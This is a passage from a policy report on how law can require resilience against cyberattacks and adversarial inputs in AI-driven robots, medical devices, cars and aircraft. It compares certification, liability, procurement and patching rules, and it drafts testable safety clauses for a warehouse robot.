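A maker normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before it makes a major change to a device. For AI, the FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the future changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely effects. If a later change stays within the plan, the maker doesn't need a new submission.

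An insulin pump that uses an AI model to choose the dose might accept glucose readings from an unknown transmitter. If researchers find this flaw, the maker can add authentication and release the patch quickly, because the FDA generally doesn't expect a new submission for a change made only to strengthen cybersecurity.

If the researchers instead find a sequence of plausible readings that leads the model to order too much insulin, retraining might fix the problem, but it could also change the doses that thousands of ordinary patients receive. The change would then affect medical performance as well as security, and the maker may need a new submission unless its plan already covers such retraining. The maker would be wise to include an emergency retraining procedure in the plan from the start, with limits on how far doses for ordinary readings may shift. Until the model is retrained, a fixed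 maximum dose set outside the model can limit the harm.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to consider information security and protect devices against unauthorised access. A notified body checks all but the lowest-risk devices. The security requirement has the same limitation as Regulation 155's remedy for tampered sensors. But from August 2028, Article 15 of the AI Act, which explicitly covers adversarial examples and data poisoning, will apply directly to AI in devices that need a notified body.

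### Aircraft

An aircraft maker in Europe needs a type certificate from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Since 2021, EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes have required protection against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could endanger the aircraft. These include malware and forged data, but not physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming. Makers usually follow the industry standard ED-202A, known in the United States as DO-326A. They analyse the threats, show EASA that the protections work, and give airlines instructions for keeping them effective.

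EASA can withhold the certificate if the evidence is inadequate. If it discovers a danger later, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires owners to correct the problem by a deadline or ground the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), its US counterpart, has usually written special security conditions for individual models. In August 2024 it proposed general rules similar to EASA's. Since February 2026, further EU rules known as Part-IS have required airlines and many other aviation organizations to manage their own information security.

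Machine learning is difficult to certify even without an attacker. For critical aircraft software, engineers trace the code back to written requirements and show that each part has a purpose. They can't do this with a neural network's weights, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "recognize the runway". Testing alone can't replace this evidence. Regulators expect any failure that could destroy a large airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing, a maker would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure, by the same calculation as in the robot's tests.

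EASA published guidance on machine learning in March 2024 and proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In the 2024 guidance, EASA asks applicants to identify threats specific to machine learning, such as poisoned data and adversarial inputs. EUROCAE and SAE, two standards organizations, have spent several years on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983. This work mainly covers models that no longer learn once in service. As of December 2026, there seems to be no binding European rule specifically for certifying such a model.

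### How the sectors compare

| Product | Who must act | Who checks | What happens on failure | Attacks on the AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars under UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle manufacturer | Approval authority, before and after sale | Refusal or withdrawal of approval | Implied by the duty to consider other relevant risks |
| Cars in China | Vehicle manufacturer | Authority and test laboratory, before sale | The model can't go on sale | Implied at most |
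| Cars in the United States | Vehicle manufacturer | NHTSA, after sale | Recall | Named only in voluntary advice |
| Medical devices in the United States | Device maker | FDA, before and after sale | Refused submission, recall or penalties | Named in draft guidance |
| Medical devices in the EU | Device maker | Notified body for most devices | No CE marking, or removal from sale | Implied now, named in law from August 2028 |
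| Large aircraft in the EU | Aircraft maker | EASA, before and after certification | No certificate, or an airworthiness directive | Named in guidance |

### Do the rules neglect deceived models?

All these rules arguably cover attacks on networks and software better than attacks that deceive a model. The binding texts mention forged updates and unauthorised access, and engineers know how to test for both. The documents that mention adversarial examples are so far voluntary, drafts or guidance, or apply only from 2028.

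The definitions may also exclude physical patterns that mislead a sensor. Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components", and a manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a road sign doesn't threaten any component. A pattern painted beside a runway to deceive an aircraft's landing camera is hard to describe as an electronic interaction, although a lawyer might call the image forged data. But the FDA can ask about a printed pattern that misleads a surgical robot, whether or not it counts as a cyberattack, because the agency reviews whether the whole device is safe and effective.

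Makers still cannot ignore such attacks. Regulation 155 requires them to assess every relevant risk, and the UN rules on automated driving require a car to avoid unreasonable risk. These general duties are weak mainly because authorities have no agreed test or limit to apply, which is also true of Article 15 of the AI Act.

False signals already commonly mislead aircraft systems without anyone breaking into them. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight staff, estimated that false GPS signals affected about 1,500 flights a day in August 2024, up from about 300 that January. Crews can usually continue with other instruments and help from air traffic control.

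The emphasis on networks is still reasonable. The known security recalls all concern ordinary flaws in connections and software, and none seems to have involved input crafted to make an AI model err.

### Recalls and penalties so far

The 2015 Jeep recall remains the best-known car recall over cybersecurity. There seems to be no public case of an authority withdrawing an approval under Regulation 155, or of an airworthiness directive issued because of a cyberattack. However, authorities don't routinely publish refusals, and a manufacturer can correct a weak application before an authority refuses it.

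In August 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States because someone nearby could have changed their settings or drained their batteries by radio. Patients could keep the implant but had to visit a clinic for new firmware. In earlier firmware updates, 0.003% of devices had stopped working completely. At that rate, updating all 465,000 would disable about 14. Doctors had to weigh this small, known risk against the risk of an attack, though nobody had reported one.

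In June 2019 Medtronic recalled older MiniMed insulin pumps because a nearby attacker could have changed the dose. Medtronic couldn't fix the pumps with software, so it offered replacements. It identified about 4,000 patients in the United States who might have been using them. If the warehouse robot's maker burns the wrong key into a chip, it will also be unable to fix the problem with software and will have to replace the hardware.

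Weak security can also cost a maker money before anyone exploits it. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) connects the FDA's requirements to the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that deceive the US government to obtain money. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations under that act. The Justice Department alleged that Illumina had sold federal agencies machines with security flaws while claiming that the software met cybersecurity standards. The department didn't have to show that anyone had hacked a machine, because the alleged offence was the false claim. The settlement did not determine whether Illumina was liable.

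## Choosing a legal instrument to mandate resilience

The rules for cars, medical devices and aircraft range from voluntary advice to approval before sale. A government that wants robots to withstand attack has to ask first whether it needs a new law, and then choose among such instruments.

### Why makers may spend too little on security

Suppose good security adds €1,000 to the price of each warehouse robot. A buyer who can't tell a secure robot from an insecure one will probably choose the cheaper one, so the maker that spent money on security loses the sale. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act, cites an estimate that security adds at least 19% to the cost of developing software. It also cites evidence that fixing a flaw late costs no more than fixing it early. If that is right, makers can't count on secure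 design to pay for itself, though its supporters often hope it will.

The maker also doesn't bear all the harm. When criminals take over thousands of badly protected cameras and use them to overload a website, the website's owner is harmed, while the cameras' owners may notice nothing. A warehouse worker injured by a robot likewise neither designed nor bought it. *Understanding the Regulatory Approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* (Chiara, 2025) describes the result as a market failure, in which makers invest less in security than would be best for society.

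Opponents of new mandates can argue that manufacturers already face plenty of pressure to secure their products. Fiat Chrysler had to recall 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers hacked one Jeep. Companies buy most robots, and they can hire testers and write security requirements into their contracts. Publicity also pushes companies to fix flaws. Google's Project Zero publishes the flaws it finds in other companies' software after a deadline, and the average time to a fix fell from 80 to 52 days. In the European Commission's public consultation, 46% of respondents denied valuing usability and price over security, and only 12% seemed to put usability and price first.

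People who answer a consultation on cybersecurity probably care about it more than most buyers do, and they don't have to spend anything to answer. Contracts are better evidence of what buyers want, but they protect the companies that sign them. A warehouse owner may negotiate compensation for lost working hours and forget the risk to a visiting driver. The think tank cep argues that uniform requirements counteract manufacturers' misaligned incentives and make it harder to pass the costs of unsafe products on to customers. The case for a mandate is therefore strongest where the victim has no contract with anyone.

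### Requiring a component or a result

A law can require a particular component, which an inspector can easily check. Since 2006, for example, new lorries in the EU have needed a digital tachograph, which records driving time and protects the records with cryptography. Some drivers held a magnet near the gearbox sensor, so the device recorded a rest while the lorry was moving. The cryptography worked but protected false data. The EU later required a second source of motion data.

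A law that required secure boot in every robot would not stop an attacker from fooling a robot's vision system with a printed patch. A required component can also become outdated. If a law had named 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures, robot makers might now have to keep using them until parliament amended it.

The alternative is to require a result and leave the design to the maker. US crash standards limit the forces on a dummy when a car hits a barrier, and makers can meet the limits however they like. This works well because the test doesn't have to account for an attacker looking for weak points. A law could require the warehouse robot to stop before touching a dummy even when a hostile tester controls the AI computer, but it could not require the AI model to resist every printed pattern, because nobody has a test for that.

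### Requiring a process or an approval

When nobody can define the right result, a law can require a process for finding and treating risks, such as the security management system in UN Regulation 155. The process can cover attacks that nobody foresaw when the law was written, and an authority can inspect one company instead of a hundred products. However, US car makers rightly object that a good process doesn't guarantee a secure product.

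Approval before sale lets an outside body stop a dangerous product before it hurts anyone. It works only if the approving body has enough skill and independence. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. The aircraft's software could push its nose down in response to one faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people.

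An authority's capacity often limits how many products it can check. If a thorough check of a robot takes one engineer 30 weeks, an authority with five engineers who each work 45 weeks a year can check only seven robots a year. The European Commission assumed that checking a product after sale would cost an authority €12,500 on average. That might pay for a document review and some simple tests, but hardly for the attacks on a complete robot described earlier.

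### When a security flaw counts as a defect

Liability makes the maker pay after someone is hurt. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but it was later corrected, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

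The injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove carelessness. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider relevant safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A robot can therefore be defective even if it works perfectly until someone attacks it. If a defect in the robot contributed to the injury, the maker also can't reduce the victim's compensation by blaming the attacker.

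Suppose the maker learns of a flaw in March and hasn't fixed it by September, when an attacker uses it to drive the robot into a worker. The robot may have been as safe as people could expect on the day of sale. But the maker still controls its software, and Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a missing security update can trigger liability for as long as the maker has that control. If the maker had supplied the update and the warehouse had never installed it, the maker would have a much better defence.

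The worker's lawyer would find it hard to prove what happened inside the AI computer. The directive helps in three ways:

- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the maker refuses.
- It also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. The Machinery Regulation's rule on foreseeable malicious attempts is a likely candidate.
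- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the worker may only have to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely.

An injury caused by a printed patch is a harder case. The court would have to decide whether people are entitled to expect a robot to stop for a person despite a misleading pattern. The maker might argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness when it sold the robot. Published attacks make that argument difficult, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence.

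The directive doesn't cover the warehouse's lost business or damage to property used only for work, so it doesn't apply to an attack that stops 2,000 robots without hurting anyone. A maker may also be unable to pay compensation. Takata, whose airbags could explode and throw out metal fragments, went bankrupt in 2017, and many victims had to claim from a limited fund.

Countries have to pass national laws to put the directive into effect, and many are late. In August 2026, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve countries had prepared drafts. The German parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the new German rules also cover apps (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky. Victims generally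 can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a late country they may have to rely on the old law. Courts will interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Procurement, labels, reporting and insurance

A government can also set security conditions on what it buys. US agencies that need cryptography generally have to buy modules validated under FIPS 140, so suppliers pay for validation even though no law requires it for sales to other customers. Purchasing conditions need no new regulator, and Illumina's settlement shows that false security claims to a government buyer can be expensive. But a manufacturer that sells only to private warehouses can ignore them.

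Labels are meant to show buyers how secure a product is, which they can't see for themselves. The US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for consumer wireless devices launched in January 2025, has had a difficult start. The FCC, the US communications regulator that runs the programme, records that CTIA Certification, one of the label's administrators, withdrew in August 2025. UL Solutions, which was to lead the programme, also left. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators* (2026) links UL Solutions' departure to the FCC chairman's concerns about the company's ties to China. In April 2026 the FCC (2026) chose ioXt Alliance as the new leader and said the two still had to finalize how to implement the programme.

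Manufacturers can opt out of even a well-run voluntary label, and the European Commission expected those making the most problematic cheap products to do so. Labels are also meant to inform buyers, and the people at risk from the warehouse robot aren't the ones buying it.

Incident reporting lets authorities see which attacks are happening and warn other makers. It costs much less than approval but depends on honest and complete reports. After a 2023 accident in San Francisco, Cruise did not disclose in its first reports to the US road safety agency that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

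Insurers have a financial reason to check security. In the nineteenth century, companies that insured steam boilers sent engineers to inspect them and could refuse to cover dangerous ones. A law can make insurance compulsory, as EU law does for cars. Compulsory insurance also protects victims if the maker can't pay. Setting the price is difficult because insurers have records of millions of car accidents but almost none of injuries from hacked robots. One flaw could also affect a whole fleet at once, so insuring 2,000 identical robots doesn't spread the risk much. An insurer may respond by excluding cyberattacks, and the policy would then add little pressure to prevent them.

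### What the EU expected its mandate to cost and save

The European Commission forecast in 2022 that the Cyber Resilience Act would cost businesses about €29 billion and national authorities €7.7 billion. It expected businesses to save between €180 billion and €290 billion a year. The estimate began with the share of incidents the act might prevent:

*50% of makers improve × 66% fewer critical vulnerabilities × 62% to 100% of incidents that exploit vulnerabilities = about 20% to 33%*

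It then multiplied this share by the yearly cost of incidents in the EU. No EU figure existed, so it took an estimate of €220 billion for Germany, from a survey of 1,067 companies, and scaled it up using Germany's share of the EU economy. This gave a yearly cost of roughly €900 billion for the EU.

Each of these numbers is weak. The 66% comes from one company, Microsoft, after it changed its development process in 2004. The German total covers theft, industrial espionage and sabotage of all kinds, including €30.5 billion for patent infringements and €22.7 billion for sales lost to counterfeit products. The European Commission acknowledges that using this total probably overstates the savings.

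If only damaged systems and extortion are counted, which make up €86.2 billion of the German losses, the forecast savings fall to about €70–110 billion a year. If makers also achieved only a third of Microsoft's improvement, the savings would be about €23–37 billion a year. At most, that roughly equals the forecast cost of €36.7 billion, although makers pay part of that cost only once. The act may still be worthwhile, but the claim that its benefits could be ten times its costs for business depends on very generous assumptions.

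The cost estimate is also uncertain. It assumes that each of 615,272 companies makes one product, which costs €140,000 to develop. That may be realistic for an app, but a 300 kg robot costs far more to develop. The forecast savings consist of losses that companies would avoid, so there is no estimate of how many injuries the act might prevent. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2022), which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, let the draft proceed but required revisions.

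### What earlier laws have measurably changed

The clearest measured effect of a security mandate so far is that carmakers stopped selling some models in Europe. In July 2024, when Regulation 155 took full effect, S&P Global Mobility checked press reports that the regulation had ended sales of nine models and confirmed five: the Porsche Boxster, 718 Cayman and Macan, and the Audi R8 and TT. S&P estimated that updating an existing model could easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features.

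Volkswagen also dropped the Up and the Transporter T6.1. DW quotes the head of the VW brand as saying that these cars would have needed a completely new electronic architecture, which was too expensive. Some of the withdrawn models were already near the end of their production, so the regulation may only have brought their withdrawal forward.

The withdrawals show that car makers took the rule seriously and that a mandate can remove products from sale, but not that attacks became rarer. Makers could also keep selling the same cars in countries without the rule. Hogg (2024) predicted that the gap might benefit Chinese brands in Europe.

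The European Commission cites a survey in which 82% of the operators rated the EU's 2016 law on the security of essential services, such as power supply, at least 4 out of 5 for its effect on security. The survey measured opinions rather than attacks, and the law did not cover devices.

Laws on device security are more relevant. California has required connected devices to have reasonable security features since 2020, and the UK banned universal default passwords on consumer devices in April 2024. Measurements of how much either law reduced attacks are hard to find. Researchers could compare how often new devices in the UK and elsewhere still accept a shared password. This would at least show whether makers changed their products.

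### Security features in chips for export control

Some proposals would require security features in powerful AI chips for a different purpose, to control who uses them and for what. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that contains an AI chip and a second processor, which checks everything going in and out. This processor could report roughly where the chip is, limit how much computing goes into training one model, or refuse to work without a valid licence. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can destroy the chip.

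Petrie and colleagues expect US export controls and demand for better protection of AI models to drive development. A US rule of January 2025 would have required strict security in some foreign data centres that run advanced models. The government withdrew it that May, before most of it applied. Chips take years to design, so a hardware mandate may outlast the policy it was meant to serve, or arrive after that policy has ended.

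The proposed protections are meant to withstand tampering even by governments that own the chips, and no existing tamper-protection standard seems to be written for this. The highest level of FIPS 140-3 requires a module to erase its keys when someone opens it, but the standard covers cryptographic modules, not a hot AI processor with all its memory. A law that only required chips to be "tamper-proof" would therefore give inspectors no test to apply. Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

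A robot law could also require the enclosure, which would make it harder to insert a false circuit between the camera and the AI computer. Other features of the proposal would be dangerous in a robot. In one version, a chip stops working unless it receives a firmware update every three months. If the warehouse robot's maker went bankrupt, its whole fleet would stop within three months. A chip that a remote authority can control also gives attackers a new target.

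### Objections to mandates

Small firms object that fixed costs hurt them most. If an assessment costs €200,000, a maker that sells 20,000 robots pays €10 per robot, while one that sells 100 pays €2,000. More than 99% of the makers the Cyber Resilience Act affects are small or medium-sized, and the European Commission could not estimate how many would leave the market. But a small company's robot can hit someone just as hard. As Chiara explains, the act requires every product to meet the essential requirements and mainly varies how the maker must prove that it does. Governments can reduce the burden through shared test laboratories and lower fees without weakening the requirements.

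A second worry is that approval slows down security patches. If approval delays a patch for 2,000 vulnerable robots by 30 days, it adds 60,000 robot-days of exposure. The law can let makers install urgent fixes first and submit the evidence afterwards, as the EUCC certification scheme does. Retrained AI models call for more caution, as in the insulin pump example.

Secure boot can also lock owners out of their own machines. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued the tractor maker Deere, alleging that it unfairly restricted repairs by limiting its full repair software to its own dealers. A robot maker could use a security mandate to justify the same restriction. To prevent this, the mandate could require makers to sell repair tools to independent workshops, and to let owners install their own software on the AI computer once support ends. The safety controller should stay locked,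 so that an owner who changes the route planner can't remove the speed limit.

Foreign makers may see a country's security rules as a trade barrier, especially if each country demands its own tests. World Trade Organization rules generally expect governments to base technical requirements on international standards where suitable ones exist. Using these standards reduces duplicate testing but gives industry more influence, since companies pay 93% to 95% of the cost of developing European standards, according to the European Commission. When the Commission asked how much the Cyber Resilience Act would harm trade, respondents rated the harm at 2.4 out of 10 for exports and 3.7 for imports.

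### Matching the instrument to the machine

The choice of legal instrument depends on how severe the harm could be, whether a test can show that a machine complies, and how much the regulator can check. One machine may need several instruments. The law can require the warehouse robot to stop in front of the dummy, but for attacks on the robot's AI model, the law has to rely on the safety controller, the maker's process and liability. If a single attack could set a whole fleet in motion, the regulator should treat the possible harm as many deaths, even if one robot would rarely kill anyone.

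| Worst likely harm | Can a test show compliance? | Regulator's capacity | Suitable instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience or small losses | Yes | Low or high | Ban on specific defects such as shared passwords, plus labels |
| Inconvenience or small losses | No | Low or high | Procurement conditions and incident reporting |
| Injury to a few people | Yes | Low | Required result that the maker tests itself, plus liability |
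| Injury to a few people | Yes | High | Required result, with outside tests on a sample of products |
| Injury to a few people | No | Low | Required safety controller, incident reporting, liability and compulsory insurance |
| Injury to a few people | No | High | The same, plus a management process that the authority audits |
| Many deaths | Yes | High | Approval before sale, based on independent tests |
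| Many deaths | No | High | Approval only for limited places and uses |
| Many deaths | Yes or no | Low | No sale without approval from a trusted foreign authority |

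## Drafting a requirement that can be checked

A law for the warehouse robot could require a result, such as stopping in front of a dummy while a hostile tester controls the AI computer. The wording of that law matters a great deal, because an inspector who can't tell whether a robot has failed can't take it off the market. Someone drafting the requirement could work through seven steps:

1. Name the harm. Here, the robot hits a person or crushes one against a shelf. Customers can deal with lost working time in their contracts.
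2. State the assumed attacker. This one knows the whole design and already controls any one component, which saves testers the months they might need to break in. The attacker doesn't falsify both safety sensors in a pair.
3. Set the outcome, which is a limit on the speed and force of any contact.
4. List acceptable evidence. Attacks on the complete robot count, but a simulation or a supplier's certificate isn't enough alone.
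5. Name the checker. The maker tests the robot first, then an independent laboratory repeats the important tests, and the authority can demand the records.
6. Set the triggers for retesting, such as a new motor controller or a newly published attack.
7. State what happens on failure. The maker must slow or park every affected robot within three days and stop selling the model until it passes.

### Three versions of one clause

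The shortest version of the outcome is "The robot shall be resilient against attacks." Any maker could claim to meet this. One laboratory might fail a robot because a printed patch stopped it for a minute, while another might pass a robot that bumped into a test dummy.

A second version is "The AI computer shall enable ECC." An inspector can check this setting in minutes, and every laboratory will get the same answer. But GPUThor took over a computer whose graphics card had ECC on, so a robot could comply and still be vulnerable. According to The Next Web, the researchers think a complete fix requires new hardware. The clause also doesn't protect against a stolen password or a printed patch.

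The third version sets an outcome:

> No single compromised component, including the AI model, may cause the robot to hit a person at more than 0.25 m/s, or to exert more than 280 newtons on a person in a brief impact or 140 newtons if the person is trapped.

An annex lists current methods of meeting the clause, including ECC, and the authority can revise the annex without a new law. If an attack like GPUThor took over the AI computer, the robot would still comply as long as the safety controller kept any contact within these limits.

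The Machinery Regulation, available on EUR-Lex, provides a precedent for this wording. Under section 1.2.1, "a fault in the hardware or the logic of the control system" must not lead to a hazardous situation. The rule applies regardless of which part fails or how the maker prevents the harm. The draft clause applies the same idea to attacks and adds numbers.

The law also has to define "component". Since GPUBreach spread from the graphics chip to the host computer, the whole AI computer should count as one component. The fleet server and each password or signing key should also count as separate components.

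The safety controller is harder to classify. If it counts as a component, a robot with only one safety controller fails the requirement, because nothing else would stop the robot if an attacker took over the controller. The law could require a second, independent way to apply the brakes, or exempt the controller and protect it with stricter rules. The draft exempts it because it is simple and has its own signing key. Requiring a second way to brake would be easier to justify for a machine that could kill many people.

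The clause also needs conditions, since no robot can stop in time for someone who steps out right in front of it. The limits could apply when the floor is dry, the person is visible to the safety sensors from at least 3.7 metres away, and the person walks no faster than 1.6 m/s. These figures come from the earlier stopping-distance calculation.

### Where the speed and force limits come from

Engineers already measure how hard a robot presses on a person. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) gives test methods for these forces and pressures. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, explains that ISO 10218-2, the 2025 standard for industrial robot applications, contains limits for them and distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact the robot pushes a person who can move away, while in quasi-static contact it traps them.

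InMotion's *Cobot Safety* gives a force limit of 140 newtons for a trapped person's chest and about twice that for a brief impact. The company finds that half the installations it sees wrongly apply the 140-newton limit to every contact, which is a good reason to include both figures in the clause.

A simple model converts force into speed. Suppose the chest acts like a spring with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and the part of the body that the robot pushes weighs 40 kg. The effective mass in a collision with a 300 kg robot is then 300 × 40 / 340, or about 35 kg. If all the energy of the impact goes into compressing the spring:

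*force = speed × √(stiffness × effective mass)*

At 2 m/s the force is about 1,880 newtons, nearly seven times the limit for a brief impact. At 0.3 m/s, the robot's speed in reduced mode, the force is 282 newtons, just above the limit. At 0.25 m/s it is 235 newtons, which leaves some margin.

These numbers are illustrative. A low robot would hit someone's legs first, and legs have different limits, so a real annex would need figures for each part of the body. The published limits also come from standards for industrial robots, which are mostly arms, so someone would have to check that those limits suit a 300 kg vehicle.

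The history of these limits is a useful model for the annex. ISO's earlier specification, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, put them in an "informative" (non-binding) annex. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of the robot standard incorporated material from that specification and added cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety. Engineers therefore had time to try the numbers before they became part of the main standard.

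### Eight clauses for the warehouse robot

The contact clause doesn't cover everything the law needs. For example, it doesn't require the maker to keep supplying updates. All the thresholds in this table are illustrative.

| Subject | Sample threshold | Evidence | How a maker could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot | The robot rejects every altered or outdated file, and its signature check withstands 100 hours of voltage glitching | Laboratory test on a production robot | Send the laboratory a specially hardened circuit board |
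| Updates | Critical fixes reach 95% of connected robots within 14 days | Signed installation records | Classify serious flaws as minor, or slow robots as disconnected |
| Memory | Contact limits hold in 300 runs while testers alter the AI computer's memory | Logs and video of every run | Steer testers towards harmless changes |
| Model inputs | Contact limits hold and emergency exits stay clear with 300 different patches up to 50 cm wide | Tests of the complete robot with secret patches | Build a robot that stops at every poster |
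| Safety controller | The robot stops from 2 m/s within 1.6 metres on a dry floor and 2.6 metres on a wet one | Measured stops with a full load | Test with new brakes and an empty robot |
| Testing | Outside testers attack the robot every year and find at least eight of ten planted flaws | A report listing versions, attempts and failures | Plant flaws that are easy to find |
| Reporting | The authority hears of an exploited flaw within 24 hours, and within 30 days of any published attack that works on the robot | Dated reports and test records | Avoid trying published attacks, so nobody confirms that they work |
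| Support period | Security fixes are free for ten years after each sale | The end date in the sales contract | Advertise a shorter life, or make fixes depend on paid hardware |

Most of these tricks are fairly easy to prevent. The laboratory can buy a robot through an ordinary dealer and choose the memory changes itself. The patch test should also require the robot to complete a minimum share of its jobs, so that a robot that stops at every poster fails. Someone other than the maker should plant the flaws. The maker should have to try every published attack on the robot's components, so that it can't avoid reporting a weakness by not testing for it.

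Some thresholds have better support than others. The stopping distances follow from the robot's speed, brakes and reaction time, and testers can measure them. The 300 runs come from the earlier statistics on failed attacks, but accepting an attack success rate of up to 1% is a judgement. The 24-hour deadline comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, and the ten years match the service life the maker promised.

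The other figures, including the 100 hours of glitching and the 14 days for updates, are judgements. The 50 cm patch is larger than the 18 cm one that defeated a real robot arm, but there is no evidence that a 60 cm poster would be harmless.

### When to test again

Retesting the whole robot after every software change would be expensive and discourage the maker from fixing flaws. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarizes the European Commission's final, non-binding guidance on that act. Under the guidance, makers have to check regularly whether new threats require new tests, not just repeat the same tests at fixed intervals, and they have to test more often if the risk is higher. After a substantial modification, they don't have to retest parts it didn't affect.

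The European Commission's draft of that guidance, from March 2026, suggests four questions about a software update, which could also serve as retest triggers:

- Does it add a new way in, such as another interface or an outside service?
- Does it make a new kind of attack possible?
- Does it make a known attack easier?
- Does it make the consequences of a known attack worse?

If the answer to all four questions is no, and the assumptions in the original risk assessment still hold, the maker can keep its earlier evidence. The draft guidance warns against judging an update by its size. In one of its examples, a small "remember me" function counts as a substantial modification because it stores login data that a thief could steal.

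For the warehouse robot, the law should add triggers that don't depend on an update, such as a different memory chip from the supplier, a published attack on a component, or an unexplained rise in memory errors across the fleet. The yearly test by outsiders would catch some changes nobody noticed.

The outcome clause makes it easier to retrain the AI model. In the memory test, the testers already treat the AI computer as hostile, so the results stay valid when the model changes. But the maker would have to repeat the patch test, which also checks for blocked exits. Each round of 300 runs takes 25 hours, so a maker that retrains four times a year needs 100 hours of testing a year.

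### A new attack in year four

Suppose the maker sells a robot in January 2028, and in 2031 researchers publish a memory attack that takes over its AI computer. The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Deadline after publication | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Maker | Checks which robots contain the affected part and warns their owners |
| 7 days | Maker | Tries the attack on a test robot and checks whether the contact limits still hold |
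| 14 days | Maker and warehouses | The maker releases a fix, and the warehouses let robots return to their docks to install it |
| 5 working days after the release | Maker | Sends the fix and its test results to the laboratory |
| 30 days | Maker | Reports the attack and the fix to the authority |
| 90 days | Laboratory | Finishes retesting the affected parts |
| 180 days | Authority | Decides whether to revise the annex |

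The maker's own test determines what it has to do after the first week. If the safety controller still keeps the robots within the contact limits, they meet the outcome clause and can keep working at full speed until the fix arrives. If the attack also reaches the safety controller, the robots have to stay parked with their motors off, because the attacker could undo a lower speed limit.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that has reason to believe its product no longer meets the requirements must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. It must also tell the supplier about a flaw in a component and share any fix it has developed. The maker would have to file the act's 24-hour report only if it learned that somebody had used the attack on a customer's robot.

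If there is no software fix, as with GPUThor, the maker could replace the AI computer or remove every way for outsiders to run programs on it. Orrick notes that if available measures can't adequately address a risk, the maker may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For example, a robot that no longer qualifies to work among people might still qualify to work in a fenced area.

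The GPUThor attack shows why the deadlines need to be this short. The researchers told NVIDIA about it on 29 April 2026, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026), and later told Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud service. NVIDIA issued its public notice on 21 August, 114 days after the researchers told it. They planned to release the attack code on 15 November.

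A robot maker that first learned of the attack from the notice would therefore have had 86 days before the code was released. If it had to wait 90 days for the laboratory before installing a fix, attackers could have had the code four days before the robots had the fix.

### How a patch can avoid full recertification

The EUCC certification scheme is the best precedent for letting the fix go first. Its rules are available in the legal database Lexaris. As in the discussion of certificates, a maker with an approved patching procedure can install a critical fix while the laboratory re-evaluates it. The same procedure can cover two other kinds of patch:

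- If the patch affects only functions outside the certified part, the maker reports it and the certificate stays the same.
- If it makes a minor change of a type agreed in advance, the maker sends it to the laboratory for review.

The fast route for critical fixes has mattered more since an amendment in December 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) gives repairing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, which requires re-evaluation. Without the fast route, a maker would have to choose between keeping its certificate and protecting its customers. The fast route doesn't cover a major change that repairs a less serious flaw, so that patch has to wait.

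The law for the warehouse robot could copy this procedure with one restriction. The maker could install urgent fixes on the AI computer immediately, because the safety controller limits the harm if a fix contains a mistake. But a mistake in the safety controller's own software could remove that protection, so the laboratory should approve any change to that software before the maker installs it, even if the robots have to stay parked for longer.

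The Cyber Resilience Act normally doesn't treat a security fix as a substantial modification. Recital 39 extends this to fixes that change some functions, as long as the product's purpose stays the same. According to the Commission's draft guidance, for example, correcting a check that could let data overflow a buffer isn't a substantial modification, but moving a product's encryption keys to an outside company is, because it creates a new dependency that the original risk assessment didn't consider.

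A maker can lose this advantage by adding new features to a security patch, since the patch doesn't exempt them from assessment. The act's annex, reproduced in Danish Standards' *Cyber Resilience Act and the horizontal standards* (2025), requires makers to supply security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. Makers worried that every small update would restart the minimum five-year support period. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) reports that this doesn't happen automatically under the final guidance.

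### Detailed rules or outcomes

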